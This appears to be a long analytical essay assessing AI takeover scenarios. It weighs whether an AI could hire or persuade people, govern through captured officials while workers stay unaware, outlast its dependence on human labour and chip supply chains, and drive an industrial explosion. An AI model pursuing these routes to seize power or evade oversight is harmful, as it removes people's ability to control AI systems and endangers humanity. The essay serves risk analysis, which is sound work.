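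The accident shows that software can cause physical disruption on several continents within hours without any robots, so the scarcity of humanoid robots is not enough reason to dismiss Claim 1. It was also an easy case for the people doing the repairs, because CrowdStrike knew the cause, published instructions the same day and had nobody working against it.

But a disabled computer is no use to an attacker who wants to govern. The failed machines couldn't run anyone's commands, and an AI that crashed the world's computers would also damage the networks, power systems and supply chains it depended on. To stay in control, it would need people to make repairs, as Delta did.

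### Hiring people

AI agents can already pay people to do physical jobs. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents post tasks through a software connection. The site now advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles.

Demand from AI agents is much smaller than the number of profiles suggests. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks visible on RentAHuman and one rival site at the end of May. The sites labelled the poster as human for 676 tasks and as an agent or bot for 72, and those 72 came from 20 account names. Posters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks, and fewer than half of all the tasks required physical action. Two rival markets were nearly empty.

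The labels may hide some automation. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found that 99 of the 303 tasks in an earlier sample had arrived through software channels, yet the site labelled the poster of each as human. A person can use those channels too, so the figure doesn't show how many tasks an AI posted on its own initiative. RentAHuman's founder told Pérez Colomé (*Hire a human*, 2026) that people who run or use agents post most of the listings.

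Workers are easier to find than tasks. The typical listing in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample drew 29 applications, and some people accept work without knowing what it is for. Pérez Colomé describes a listing that offered €9 to walk slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. The listing gave no reason, but someone did it. In Budapest, someone earned $70 for holding up a sign for two hours. The sign read "An AI hired me for this job", but the client was an artist testing the website.

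AI agents have also hired regular staff. The company Andon Labs put them in charge of a café and a shop. Fortune (2026) reports that the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. The shop's agent, Luna, hired two full-time workers. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* adds that Luna made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the shop workers' wages, so those workers don't depend on Luna for their jobs.

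These cases make it credible that an AI could hire people for a few hundred errands, but hiring an army would cost far more. At the Budapest rate of $35 an hour, 164 million full-time workers would cost about $11.5 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the world's output. Even at $10,000 each, they would cost $1.6 trillion, more than half of the world's military spending. An AI could not raise or move that much money without the banks' cooperation, unless it took over the states that already pay soldiers and police.

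### Persuading people

Persuasion might take fewer resources, and AI systems are better at it than most people expect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 leading competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did paid research in advance and could win cash prizes.

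The AI systems moved people's agreement with a policy 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Nearly half of those who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI. In another test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

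The advantage seems to come from the amount of text rather than any special insight into people. The AI systems wrote replies about five times as long as the debaters' and delivered them almost instantly. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. This is one of the few physical tasks where thinking and writing faster clearly helps, although the other person still has to spend a quarter of an hour reading.

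But when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether an AI could persuade people while hiding its purpose. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For one group, it argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for the payment had moved by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from chance. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

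The chatbot was limited mainly by a lack of chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had heard it mention the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics for every user. Even then, 40% never encountered the argument. On a finer measure of attitudes, the hidden attempt had about a tenth of the effect of the open one. If that effect came entirely from the 60% who heard the argument, it would be about a sixth as strong for them as the open attempt's effect, so passing remarks also seem to persuade less than a full conversation.

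Both studies measured averages over ordinary people, but a plot might need only a few well-placed supporters. An AI with hundreds of millions of users could search for the small minority most willing to help it, which neither study tested. But anyone it approached might report it, so each approach would add to its risk of being exposed.

### Why people would keep obeying

Getting people to give 21 pence more to charity, or to walk in circles for €9, doesn't show that they would take orders from an AI. To take control, an AI would need people to keep doing burdensome and sometimes dangerous things, even after they learn who is giving the instructions and while others urge them to stop. No experiment has come close to testing whether people would do this. An AI could pay them only while it had money, and the people who run the banks could block the payments. It could repeat its arguments when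 their effect wore off, but its opponents could use AI persuaders too.

Soldiers and officials give a state lasting obedience because they draw a salary, believe its orders are lawful and expect their colleagues to obey too. Each would take a risk by refusing alone. An AI that acted through a recognised government would benefit from all of this, and most of the people carrying out its decisions might never deal with it directly. Millions of drivers and couriers already take instructions from an app without asking whether a person or a program chose the route.

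Such borrowed authority works at once, so it fits the deadlines of both Claim 1 and Claim 2, but the lawful holders of the office can withdraw it. If an AI issued orders in a minister's name without permission, staff would follow them only until the minister found out and could reach them. If the minister and the generals wanted the AI to stay in charge, its authority could last for years. A scenario for Claim 2 therefore doesn't need robots, but it does need a reason why the people at the top would not take their authority back, or why those below would ignore them if they tried.

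## Find out how long it would depend on human workers

An AI that governed through ministers and generals would still depend on electricians, miners and chip engineers. Claim 3 is that it could manage without any of them. Ajeya Cotra calls this self-sufficient AI. In January 2026 she defined it in Planned Obsolescence as a set of AI systems and supporting machines that could keep making more copies of the AI indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Knowing how to do the work isn't enough to meet this definition. An AI might know how to run every power station but not have enough robots to replace the people who run them.

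In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures progress by how far output would fall if people stopped working. Today it would fall by 100% in every major sector, because even the best tractors don't farm by themselves. She calls a sector's machines adequate once they can produce anything at all on their own. Claim 3 requires more, since machines that took years to make one chip would lose hardware faster than they replaced it. Cotra thinks AI research is already close to adequacy. She expects AI hardware production to reach it later, once AI is in use at enough sites and has enough robots to operate.

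### Trace the chain

We can find out where an AI depends on people by listing everything a running chip needs, then everything those things need. For each item, we can estimate how long existing stocks would last if people stopped supplying it, and how long the AI would take to start producing it. If the stock runs out first, the AI still needs people for that item.

The table shows how long people take to add capacity today. Its figures for chip factories and rare earths come from *The Silicon Leash*, a blog essay that collects them from other publications. The rest are approximate industry figures for 2025.

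| Link | Main suppliers | Time to add capacity | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi | 3–5 years | Blades and castings |
| Large transformers | Dozens of companies | 2–3 years | Special steel, skilled winders |
| Cooling equipment | Dozens of companies | 6–12 months | Large chillers |
| Fast memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 2–3 years | Clean-room space |
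| Advanced chips | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | 3–5 years | Factory space and packaging |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Over a year per machine | Mirrors, which only Zeiss makes |
| Rare-earth processing | China (85–90%) | 7–10 years | Refining plants |

An EUV machine prints the finest patterns on a chip with extreme ultraviolet light, which it produces by hitting 50,000 droplets of tin per second with a laser. According to *The Silicon Leash*, ASML spent 17 years and more than €6 billion developing the technology and relies on over 5,000 suppliers.

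Even a dominant supplier can sometimes be replaced. Ukraine once produced about half of the purified neon that chip factories use. The Russian invasion in 2022 stopped most of that production, and the factories responded by drawing on their stocks and finding other sources. But they had a whole economy of chemists, traders and lorry drivers to help them, and an AI without people would have to replace that economy too.

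Other links would fail before the ones that take longest to rebuild. If ASML closed tomorrow, every chip now in use would keep running, but if the cooling pumps in a data centre stopped, its chips would have to shut down within minutes. If the grid failed, most data centres would have enough diesel to run for one to three days.

### How fast chips wear out

Suppose nobody replaces failed chips and a fraction *f* of those still working fails each year. After *t* years, the share that still works is:

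**share working = (1 − f)^t**

Much of the debate about *f* is based on one training run, for Meta's Llama 3 model. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* reports that the run used 16,384 H100 GPUs (the type of chip that most AI runs on). Over 54 days, faulty GPUs interrupted it 148 times and faults in their attached memory interrupted it 72 times. If each interruption counts as one failed chip, 9% of the chips would fail per year, leaving 62% working after five years.

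Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* puts the rate at one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or 17.5% a year. That is almost exactly the Llama run's total chip-hours divided by all 419 of its unexpected interruptions, so the rate probably includes network and software faults as well.

Even 9% overstates wear, because an interruption doesn't always mean the chip has failed. In two studies cited by *Leto* (2026), restarting the training on the same hardware solved 22.7% of failures at ByteDance and 73% of those in a study of 256 GPUs. If the same shares applied to Meta's GPU faults, between 2.4% and 7% of the chips would need repair or replacement each year.

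Meta's newer data also suggest a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job with about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 run had 3.8, assuming the usual eight chips per server. Faults in the chips and their memory caused just under a third of the interruptions in the newer job, a rate of about 3% per chip per year.

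Older chips can also last well. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 128 second-hand V100 GPUs, a model released in 2018, for a year. Only one GPU failed permanently, along with five ordinary processors and two network cards. Resets fixed the other 50 faults. The researchers had removed weak chips beforehand, and one failure among 128 GPUs is compatible with a true annual failure rate between almost zero and about 4%.

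*SSH-Net* (2026) analyses a much larger sample from the Titan supercomputer. Over nearly seven years, 4,220 of its 19,319 GPUs had at least one serious fault. That is about 3.5% a year, or somewhat more because the operators installed some of the GPUs late. GPUs in the top third of each cabinet failed more often, which the researchers attribute to the cooling system.

The highest failure rates come from IBM, where 2% to 5% of AI hardware failed each month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Many of these failures required repair by the manufacturer, so an AI without people would have lost that hardware unless it could do the repairs itself.

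| Evidence | Yearly rate | Working after 5 years | Working after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-hand V100s | 0.8% | 96% | 92% |
| Titan | 3.5% | 84% | 70% |
| Llama 3 run | 9% | 62% | 39% |
| IBM, lower figure | 22% | 30% | 9% |
| IBM, higher figure | 46% | 5% | 0.2% |

If 9% failed each year, the world's 40 million running H100-equivalents would shrink to 25 million in five years and 6 million in twenty. At Binder's 120 W per copy, 6 million could still run about 42 million copies of an AI. The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but the real decline would probably speed up as solder joints and fans wear out. Even so, chips can outlast the five to seven years people often give as their lifetime. According to BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, Google still uses seven- and eight-year-old AI chips at full capacity. Data centres often retire chips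 because newer ones do more work per watt.

Servers would still need repairs. If 9% of chips failed each year and a server stopped for good whenever one of its eight chips failed, only 2% of servers would be running after five years, even though 62% of the chips still worked. Swapping parts would take little labour, however. Cao and colleagues replaced one part per 16 GPUs in a year. At that rate, 40 million chips would need 2.5 million replacements a year. If each took half an hour, about 600 full-time workers could do them all, not counting travel between sites. A few thousand robots could do the same job even if they were ten times slower than people. Making the replacement parts would take far more labour, but an AI could put that off for years by taking parts from broken servers.

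The equipment around the chips may be a bigger problem than the chips. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of records from Delta, an American research computer with 1,168 GPUs. The whole system went down eight times, never because of GPU errors. Three outages came from networks, two from file storage, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply.

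### If everyone died

Jeffrey Heninger argued on the AI Impacts blog in 2023 that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI. The failure data weaken his point about chips wearing out, but not his point that people run the power stations. He also answers several objections, including that an AI might be able to work out how to do everything itself. He replies that the AI would be risking its future on those skills unless it had tested them, and that people would notice the tests, because an AI running its own chip factory is easier to spot than one lying about its goals.

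Heninger is probably right that people would notice, but they might not be alarmed. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their equipment makers to race to automate themselves, because that would make production faster and cheaper. An AI could then have its skills tested in public, with its customers paying for the tests.

The simplest reply to Heninger is that an AI could wait. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, including the ability to carry on without people. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* answers that an AI that had already taken control would be in no hurry. This answers the objection about timing, but it assumes the AI can stay in control while it depends on human workers, which is Claim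 1 over a much longer period.

Another reply is that the AI could keep the necessary people working. Heninger doubts that it could persuade them all, but these people already work for employers whose aims they may not share. An AI that controlled the employers wouldn't have to persuade each engineer, as long as the engineers didn't know about its control or didn't mind it.

One reader commented under Heninger's post that an AI would obviously need people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question was how many.

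### Could it start small?

The shortest estimates of how long an AI would depend on human workers come from people who think it could rebuild from what a dead civilisation left behind. Critics usually reply that the electricity would fail long before the AI could build anything. Even a fully staffed grid can collapse quickly. On 28 April 2025, Spain lost 15 GW of generation in about five seconds, and both Spain and Portugal lost power. Engineers took until the next morning to restart the grid, using hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco.

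Nobody has measured how long a grid would last without people. Informal guesses range from days to about two weeks. An AI that controlled the switching systems might keep a grid running longer, since many gas and hydroelectric plants already run by remote control. But it would lose a power line whenever a tree fell on one, and coal plants would stop when their conveyors jammed or their coal ran out.

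Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, imagines a very capable AI that doesn't need the grid. It runs on one chip and has a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Each time the robots salvage another chip and panel, they add a copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scrap. Solar panels last about 30 years, so the AI would have decades to rebuild industry.

The world's solar panels could generate enough power for AI data centres. In 2024 they produced an average of about 240 GW, several times the 44 GW that AI data centres could draw. But most panels are far from data centres, and many home systems switch off when the grid fails, so the robots would have to rewire them.

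Byrnes's scenario depends heavily on how much computing one mind needs. The panels on a typical house supply about 1 kW on average. At Carlsmith's lowest estimate of the brain's computing, 1 kW would run about 250 minds on chips like those at Colossus 2. At his highest, one mind would need about 50 H100s and the panels of 43 houses, and two robots could hardly set that up before something broke. Older chips would make the power problem worse. Cao and colleagues found that V100s running a 70-billion-parameter model caused about 40 times as much carbon emission per token as current hardware, mainly because they used more electricity.

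Eventually the AI would need new chips. Byrnes thinks a supply chain built for simplicity could be far smaller than today's, which companies have optimised for cost. His example is electron-beam lithography, which draws patterns on a chip with a thin beam of electrons. These machines can draw finer details than EUV machines and are much easier to build, but they are extremely slow. He suggests that an AI could make up for that by filling warehouses with millions of them.

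A rough calculation shows what this would involve. The time to write one layer is:

**writing time = dose × area / beam current**

With a dose of 100 millionths of a coulomb per square centimetre and a beam of 10 billionths of an ampere, an electron-beam machine takes 11 hours to write about 4 square centimetres, half the surface of a chip the size of an H100. An EUV machine prints more than 10,000 areas of that size in an hour. If the chip had 70 such layers, one electron-beam machine would finish about 11 chips a year. Replacing 9% of 40 million chips each year would take roughly 330,000 machines, even if every chip worked.

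That is a huge number, but robots that could build one machine might eventually build them all. The greater difficulty is that lithography is only one step in making a chip. The AI would also have to purify silicon, deposit and etch thin layers, and produce very pure chemicals. Nobody has designed a complete chain of simple machines for all this, so any estimate of its size is a guess.

Maintaining an AI therefore takes much less than expanding it. With its own power supply, cooling and a few thousand skilled repair robots, a large AI population might keep running on existing chips for a decade or two. To grow beyond what those chips can support, it would need most of the chain in the table or a simpler replacement for it.

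### What Cotra and Lee disagree about

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and might exist within five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. In the debate with Cotra, Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within twenty years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening.

Lee and Cotra disagree first about robots' bodies. Lee thinks no current robot comes close to the human hand, which has a great many touch sensors and can pick things up without crushing them. Cotra thinks the main problem is more likely to be the robots' software. If she is right, better software could make existing robots useful almost at once. Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines, for instance with bigger knobs.

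He worries at least as much about repairs. He once wrote that Starship's delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere, since they worked well and needed no breakthrough. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots still weren't everywhere. He suspects repair costs and low profits were part of the reason. A humanoid whose elbow motor wears out after a week would be far less practical than a human body that lasts for decades.

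Whether weekly breakdowns matter depends on how much work each repair takes:

**share of labour lost to repairs = hours of work per repair / hours worked between breakdowns**

Suppose a robot works 140 hours and then breaks. If another robot can fix it in 10 hours, including the work of making the spare part, repairs use 7% of the robots' labour. If the repair takes 200 hours of work in mines, foundries and motor factories, the robots need more labour than they supply, so their number shrinks. A company can run such robots at a profit as long as people make the parts, so commercial success wouldn't show that the robots could maintain themselves.

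Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, the skills that people have but have never written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies have a financial motive to train AI systems on these skills, and that a very intelligent AI could learn them by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

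*The Silicon Leash* supports Lee's side by comparing TSMC with Samsung. Both use ASML's machines, but by its figures over 90% of TSMC's most advanced chips worked in 2025, compared with about 50% of Samsung's. Engineers for TSMC's Arizona factory also had to train in Taiwan for 12 to 18 months. The essay concludes that an AI would need human cooperation for at least 10 to 20 years.

Samsung lacks some of TSMC's knowledge and still makes advanced chips. An AI that did no better than Samsung would need 1.8 times as many silicon wafers as TSMC to make the same number of working chips, which might ruin a company but not an AI without competitors. The training in Taiwan shows that engineers can pass on much of this knowledge within two years when they cooperate. Neither case shows how long it would take to recover the knowledge if everyone who had it died.

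Finally, they disagree about how many people an AI would still need when robots did most of the work. Both think the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people. Cotra suggests a few thousand might eventually be enough. Lee thinks it would take far more, because the last 1% of each job is spread all over the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person now and then, someone has to be in Chile. If the chain had 100,000 such sites and each needed one person on duty at all times, it would take about 420,000 people working 40 hours a week, even if they were idle most of the day.

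The number of workers an AI needs also affects how vulnerable it would be to a refusal to work. Cotra points out that if it needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people, a small group of willing or coerced workers could keep it running.

### What observation could settle

Some of these disputes will shrink as people collect data. Cotra wants graphs of how robot hands improve and how many humanoids factories make. Lee would watch the cost of robots and how easy they are to repair. He treats humanoids as the main warning sign because he expects specialised machines to leave some work for people. Cotra would also count automation by other machines. She wants someone to map the whole chain, count the people it needs and track that number over time.

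Other observations would test the claims about repair and knowledge more directly. A company could lock people out of a data centre for a year and count how often robots failed to fix something. Researchers could give an AI and its robots an old chip factory without its staff and see how long they took to make a working chip. Failure rates for today's chips will also become clearer as the chips age.

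None of this would show whether a much more intelligent AI could skip the robots. Cotra thinks it might direct laboratory research to create small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She has argued elsewhere that AI civilisation would probably develop molecular nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, within a year or two of reaching vast numbers of superhuman agents. Epoch AI replied in July 2026 that people should think harder about what such projects would take. Lee expects a different kind of technology to take decades. Slow progress in robotics would not be evidence against Cotra's second route. A scenario that relies on that route needs its own account of the experiments and how long they would take.

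If an AI starts with the industry of 2026 and makes no such invention, Claim 3 can't come true within days, and even a few years would be very fast. New chip factories alone take three to five years to build, and most of the robots to run them don't exist yet.

It may also be hard to tell when Claim 3 has become true. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people do occasional tasks, and nobody knows how hard those people would be to replace. Even a factory that ran for a year with its doors locked would be using spare parts from factories where people work.

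## Estimate how fast an industry run by machines could grow

If machines could do every job in the chain from mines to chips, they could make more machines, which could make still more. An industrial explosion is the very fast growth in physical production that might follow. Cotra and Lee disagree about when, or whether, full automation will arrive. The growth models start from the day it arrives and estimate how often output could double after that.

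The starting size matters less than people tend to expect. If an automated sector begins at 0.1% of the economy and everything else stands still, the number of doublings it needs to match the rest is:

**doublings = log₂(1 / starting share)**

That gives ten doublings, which would take ten years if the sector doubled every year and about five months if it doubled every two weeks. After five doublings the sector would still be only 3% the size of the rest of the economy, so anyone who judged it by size at that point would probably dismiss it. A sector that started at 1% would still need about seven doublings.

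### AI managers first, then robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages in which AI systems first direct human workers, then control robots that replace those workers, and finally turn to nanotechnology.

*The Industrial Explosion* estimates that output would rise about tenfold in the first stage, and a forum version of the paper adds that this could happen within a few years. The estimate multiplies a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers who switch to manual jobs, which gives 12, rounded down to 10. The first factor comes from studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average ones. The second comes from a finding that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The paper offers no evidence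 for the third.

The tripling looks too high. In the American data Binder uses, a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. He thinks AI could close only about a third of such gaps, because the rest reflects things like location, pricing and measurement error. Replacing the tripling with his figure cuts the tenfold gain to less than fivefold. Extra workers also need extra equipment and materials, since twice as many bricklayers can't build twice as many houses with the same supply of bricks. Even a fivefold gain would be enormous, and it wouldn't require robots, so it could come during the period that Claim 2 describes.

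For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots could double in about a year. One of their two methods starts from American manufacturers, which in 2022 produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The paper prints billions, which must be a slip.) If all of that value were new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar then guess that AI control would make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

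Their other method, which they give less weight, estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average pace would do work worth $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But a growing robot population needs new factories, and their cost would have to be recovered in about a year instead of being spread over ten. That raises the estimate to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then halve it because they assume that human brainwork makes up half the current cost of a robot.

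These estimates are also less certain than the headline figure suggests. The main text gives a doubling time "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while stocks of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled in about two.

### From a year to a fortnight

Growth could speed up as manufacturers gain experience. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings of production. If robots cost half as much, the same effort builds twice as many, so their growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population.

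They think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But rats eat food that plants have already made, and a robot population would have to build its own power supply, so this comparison shows only that complex bodies can multiply quickly when something else supplies their energy.

Davidson and Hadshar also check whether Earth could support enough robots for their numbers to double that fast. 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10^14 robots at 100 W each, a billion times the number of humanoids built by early 2025. Reaching that number would take about 30 doublings, enough for even slow learning to bring the doubling time down to a few days.

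However, the power supply can double far fewer times than the number of humanoids, which starts from almost nothing. Human civilisation already uses about 20 TW (a terawatt is a thousand gigawatts), and 5% of sunlight is about 10,000 TW, so power can double only about nine times before it reaches the same ceiling. By Davidson and Hadshar's own figures, costs in energy industries halve after every 2 to 10 doublings. A one-year doubling time would then fall to between 16 days and six and a half months by the time power reached the ceiling. They acknowledge that other kinds of equipment could slow the growth in robots in this way.

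### A two-industry example

The manufacturing estimate also assumes that mines and power stations repay their capital as quickly as factories do. Binder avoids that assumption in his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* by using input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from the others.

A toy economy shows how the method works. It has 100 identical machines and makes only metal and more machines. A machine in a mill produces 2 tonnes of metal a year. A machine in a workshop uses 2 tonnes of metal a year to build one new machine. If half the machines work in mills and half in workshops, the mills produce 100 tonnes a year, exactly enough for the workshops to build 50 machines. The number of machines grows by 50% a year as long as the economy keeps splitting them equally.

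No other split gives faster lasting growth. Economists call this maximum the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it. An economy can reach this rate only if it reinvests everything it produces.

| Change to the toy economy | Growth in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A tenth of the machines wear out each year | 40% |
| Poor ore halves what a mill machine produces | 33% |
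| All machines run twice as many hours | 100% |
| 90 machines start in mills and only 10 in workshops | 10% in the first year |

Poor ore doubles the work needed to make metal but reduces growth by only a third, because the workshops run as well as before. In the last row, the economy has plenty of machines, but most are in the wrong industry, as in today's economy.

Binder solves the same puzzle for 398 industries:

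**x = Ax + Dx + gKx**

Here *x* lists the yearly output of every industry. *A* gives the materials and services that each unit of output uses up, *D* the replacements for worn-out equipment, and *K* the equipment an industry must own for each unit of yearly output. In the equation, everything the economy makes goes into one of those uses. A computer finds the growth rate *g* at which all industries can expand together.

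### Binder's results and what slows growth

Binder keeps the production methods of 2017 and replaces the workers with robots and computers. The table shows doubling times in months, and each row adds another cost to those included in the rows above it.

| Costs included | Present working hours | Round-the-clock shifts | Every hour of the week, no downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
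| Robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Poorer ore and the move away from fossil fuels | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Waiting time for buildings and equipment | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Working hours greatly affect the growth rate, because a factory can produce more by running all night without extra buildings. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, since robots can work day and night but furnaces still need maintenance.

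The second row assumes a robot body that costs $30,000. Even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, a robot economy with round-the-clock shifts would still double in 18 months, up from 11. Binder has written that a tenfold increase would make no significant difference, which is hard to reconcile with his own table.

Binder finds that poorer metal ores lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, out of 0.79. Miners today dig copper ore that averages about 0.5% copper, down from 2% in 1900. By the time the economy was ten times its present size, they would be digging ore with about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

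Oil is scarcer, and building an economy four times as large with present methods would use up most of what remains. If solar panels with four hours of battery storage powered everything instead, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.45 per year, a doubling time of about 18 months. Even that rate is probably too high, because four hours of storage wouldn't keep a factory running through the night.

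Construction time slows growth because materials sit idle until a building is finished. If buildings took an average of two years to start contributing to production, the doubling time in the second row would rise from 11 months to 17.

The last row uses a standard economic model of how much people save. Binder also gives a simpler estimate: an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. An AI that controlled the economy and cared little for human comfort might reinvest much more.

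These results aren't peculiar to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser tables for 18 rich countries. Leaving out Britain and Ireland, whose data have known faults, he found doubling times from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany.

### The first few years

In an economy growing at the maximum rate, machinery would make up 17% of output, compared with 1% in the United States now, and construction would make up 20%, compared with 5%. Binder therefore modelled how the United States could make this shift if people kept consuming as much as they do today.

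Machinery and metal production double within months, because they start small compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity and the other utilities grow the slowest of the essential industries, because they are already large and need a lot of equipment for each unit of output. Their output takes 2.4 years to double even with round-the-clock work, full reinvestment and no construction delays. With half of all output reinvested and a half-year delay before new equipment starts working, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, but the second takes only 2.3 more.

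In this model the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Tearing down houses and shops for their materials would save a few months at most, because people are using most of those buildings and little of the material suits a factory.

Investing more doesn't speed up growth in proportion. In a simpler calculation, Binder supposes that investors put 13% of national output into an automated sector every year. Total output then doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, which is 130 times less, the doubling takes about twelve years.

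All of these times are counted from the day machines can do every job, so they don't include the time it takes to get there. Binder also assumes a single planner who makes no mistakes. To outproduce the rest of the world two years after the first fully capable robots, an AI would need either better technology than Binder assumes or a large head start in factories.

### Better methods of production

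Present methods suit a world in which labour is expensive and workers have human needs. A mining company with no workers would not need offices, canteens, driver's cabs or a payroll department. Binder calculates that, with round-the-clock work and fast construction, this change alone would cut the doubling time to nine and a half months. Of all the improvements he considers, he is most confident in this one.

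Fast growth also makes it worthwhile to build less durable equipment. For most of its life, a machine built to last 30 years would be a negligible part of a much larger economy, so it makes sense to build a cheaper one that wears out sooner. Cheap robot labour would also make some older methods worthwhile again. A 1947 steel mill might employ fifty workers where a modern one employs five, but it needs less machinery per tonne of steel. Binder had a program choose the best recipe for each product from American tables for five different years between 1947 and 2017.

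His central estimate with such improvements is a doubling time of four to eight months. The lower end is less reliable because he could compare goods with those of earlier decades in only 97 of the 398 industries, and some of those comparisons use prices instead of physical quantities.

As growth speeds up, the wait for new equipment matters more. For an economy with a single industry, Binder gives:

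**g = r × e^(−gτ)**

Here *r* is the growth rate without delay and *τ* is the time between producing a piece of equipment and putting it to use. Suppose better technology raises *r* from 1 per year to 10. Without a delay, the doubling time falls from eight months to 25 days. With a half-year delay, it falls only from about a year to three months. So anyone proposing a scenario with very short doubling times has to explain how the AI would build factories faster, as well as how it would make them more productive.

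### Energy payback

Energy sets another limit. The energy payback time is how long a power source needs to produce the energy that went into building it. If the source spends all its output on copying itself:

**shortest doubling time = 0.69 × energy payback time**

Large solar farms with today's silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them, so they couldn't double their capacity in less than about eight months on their own power. Binder asked how far engineers could shorten that without nanotechnology.

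Binder's solar panel is designed to last one year, so it can leave out most of the material in an ordinary panel, which is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. The design is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, and robots would roll it out over the ground and staple it down. Batteries made from iron ore would store power for the night, and aluminium cables would carry power 1,000 km. In 10.4 days, the whole system would generate as much energy as it took to build.

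The factories that make the film and cables take energy to build too. The faster everything grows, the less time each factory has had to earn back its share. With *g* as growth per day, Binder's numbers give:

**10.4g + 154g² = 1**

The first term is the energy in the solar power system and the second is the energy in the factories. The solution is a growth rate of about 5% a day.

| What Binder counts | Shortest doubling time |
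|---|---|
| Energy to make the film, batteries and cables | 7 days |
| Energy to build the factories as well | 13 days |
| Time to process materials and build the factories as well | 16 days |

Using the power on the spot would bring the last figure down to about ten days. Delays of up to twelve days at every step of the supply chain would raise it to about a month.

Parts of the design are unproven. Nobody yet makes its type of solar cell on a large scale, and the catalyst in the batteries has lasted hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last a year. Under Binder's assumptions, the film delivers about 40 W per square metre averaged over day and night, so generating 20 TW would take an area of film the size of Spain, and robots would have to replace all of it every year.

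More importantly, ten days to a month is a limit for energy alone. Binder finds that industry using today's methods, without offices and other human overheads, could double in seven months, or in five and a half if energy were free. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He thinks robots and chips could be even harder to speed up, because their supply chains are longer. So he has shown that energy need not prevent industry from doubling every fortnight, but not that industry could grow that fast.

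### Waste heat

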